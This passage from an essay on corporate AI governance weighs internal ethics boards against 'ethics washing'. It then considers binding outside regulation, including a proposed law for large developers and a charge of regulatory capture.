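Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company sets up an ethics body to look responsible while carrying on as before. On this view, a weak ethics board is worse than none because it reassures customers and lawmakers, and executives can cite its reviews when someone calls for a law. Even directors who sincerely value their ethics board may assume that it would have told them about any serious problem, including those it never saw.

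Defenders reply that even a weak ethics board adds a check, and that more advice can't make a company less safe. Whether they are right depends on how much outside pressure eases because the ethics board exists. Suppose outside pressure alone would stop 30 percent of a company's bad decisions, and the ethics board independently stops 24 percent of the rest, as in year one of the invented scorecard. The company would be worse off with the ethics board only if outside pressure then stopped less than about 8 percent. If the ethics board stopped just 5 percent of the rest, a fall in outside pressure from 30 to 26 percent would cancel its benefit. The defence is therefore stronger the more effective the ethics board is.

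Nobody seems to have measured how much outsiders ease their pressure on a company once it has an ethics board. Advisory bodies sometimes increase that pressure, as OpenAI's expert council did over adult mode and Axon's advisers did over the Taser drone. But both were outside bodies, and members of an internal board have less freedom to embarrass the company.

A charter can limit misuse of the ethics board's review by forbidding the company to cite it in public unless the company also publishes the request, the vote and the directors' answer. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would probably refuse this clause. An honest company might also refuse it to protect trade secrets, but could be asked to accept a version that lets it remove technical details from what it publishes.

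### The case for binding oversight from outside

Unlike an internal ethics board, an outside authority can require competing companies to wait together, give full weight to harm to third parties, and employ staff whom the company doesn't pay. Legal force also seems to matter, because Meta has followed binding rulings much better than advice.

Amodei has outlined a law for the largest developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules that suit them. The charge deserves an answer because a leading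 company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small competitor. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would partly address this concern.

Governments also have their own interests. At Nvidia, the government pressed for the chief executive's return, and the directors accepted its assurance about national security before their own investigation had finished. A regulator under similar pressure might approve a dangerous model because a president wanted it on the market. Outside officials learn of plans later than employees do. The experience of American banks also suggests that companies can comply with a mandate without becoming safer.

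These weaknesses are a reason to connect an outside authority to people inside the company. A law could require the directors to tell the regulator within ten days whenever they override the ethics board's request for a delay, and to attach the ethics board's objection. This would pass the ethics board's early knowledge to someone with the power to stop a release. Management might then start choosing members who seldom object, so the law would also have to protect how the ethics board appoints its members.
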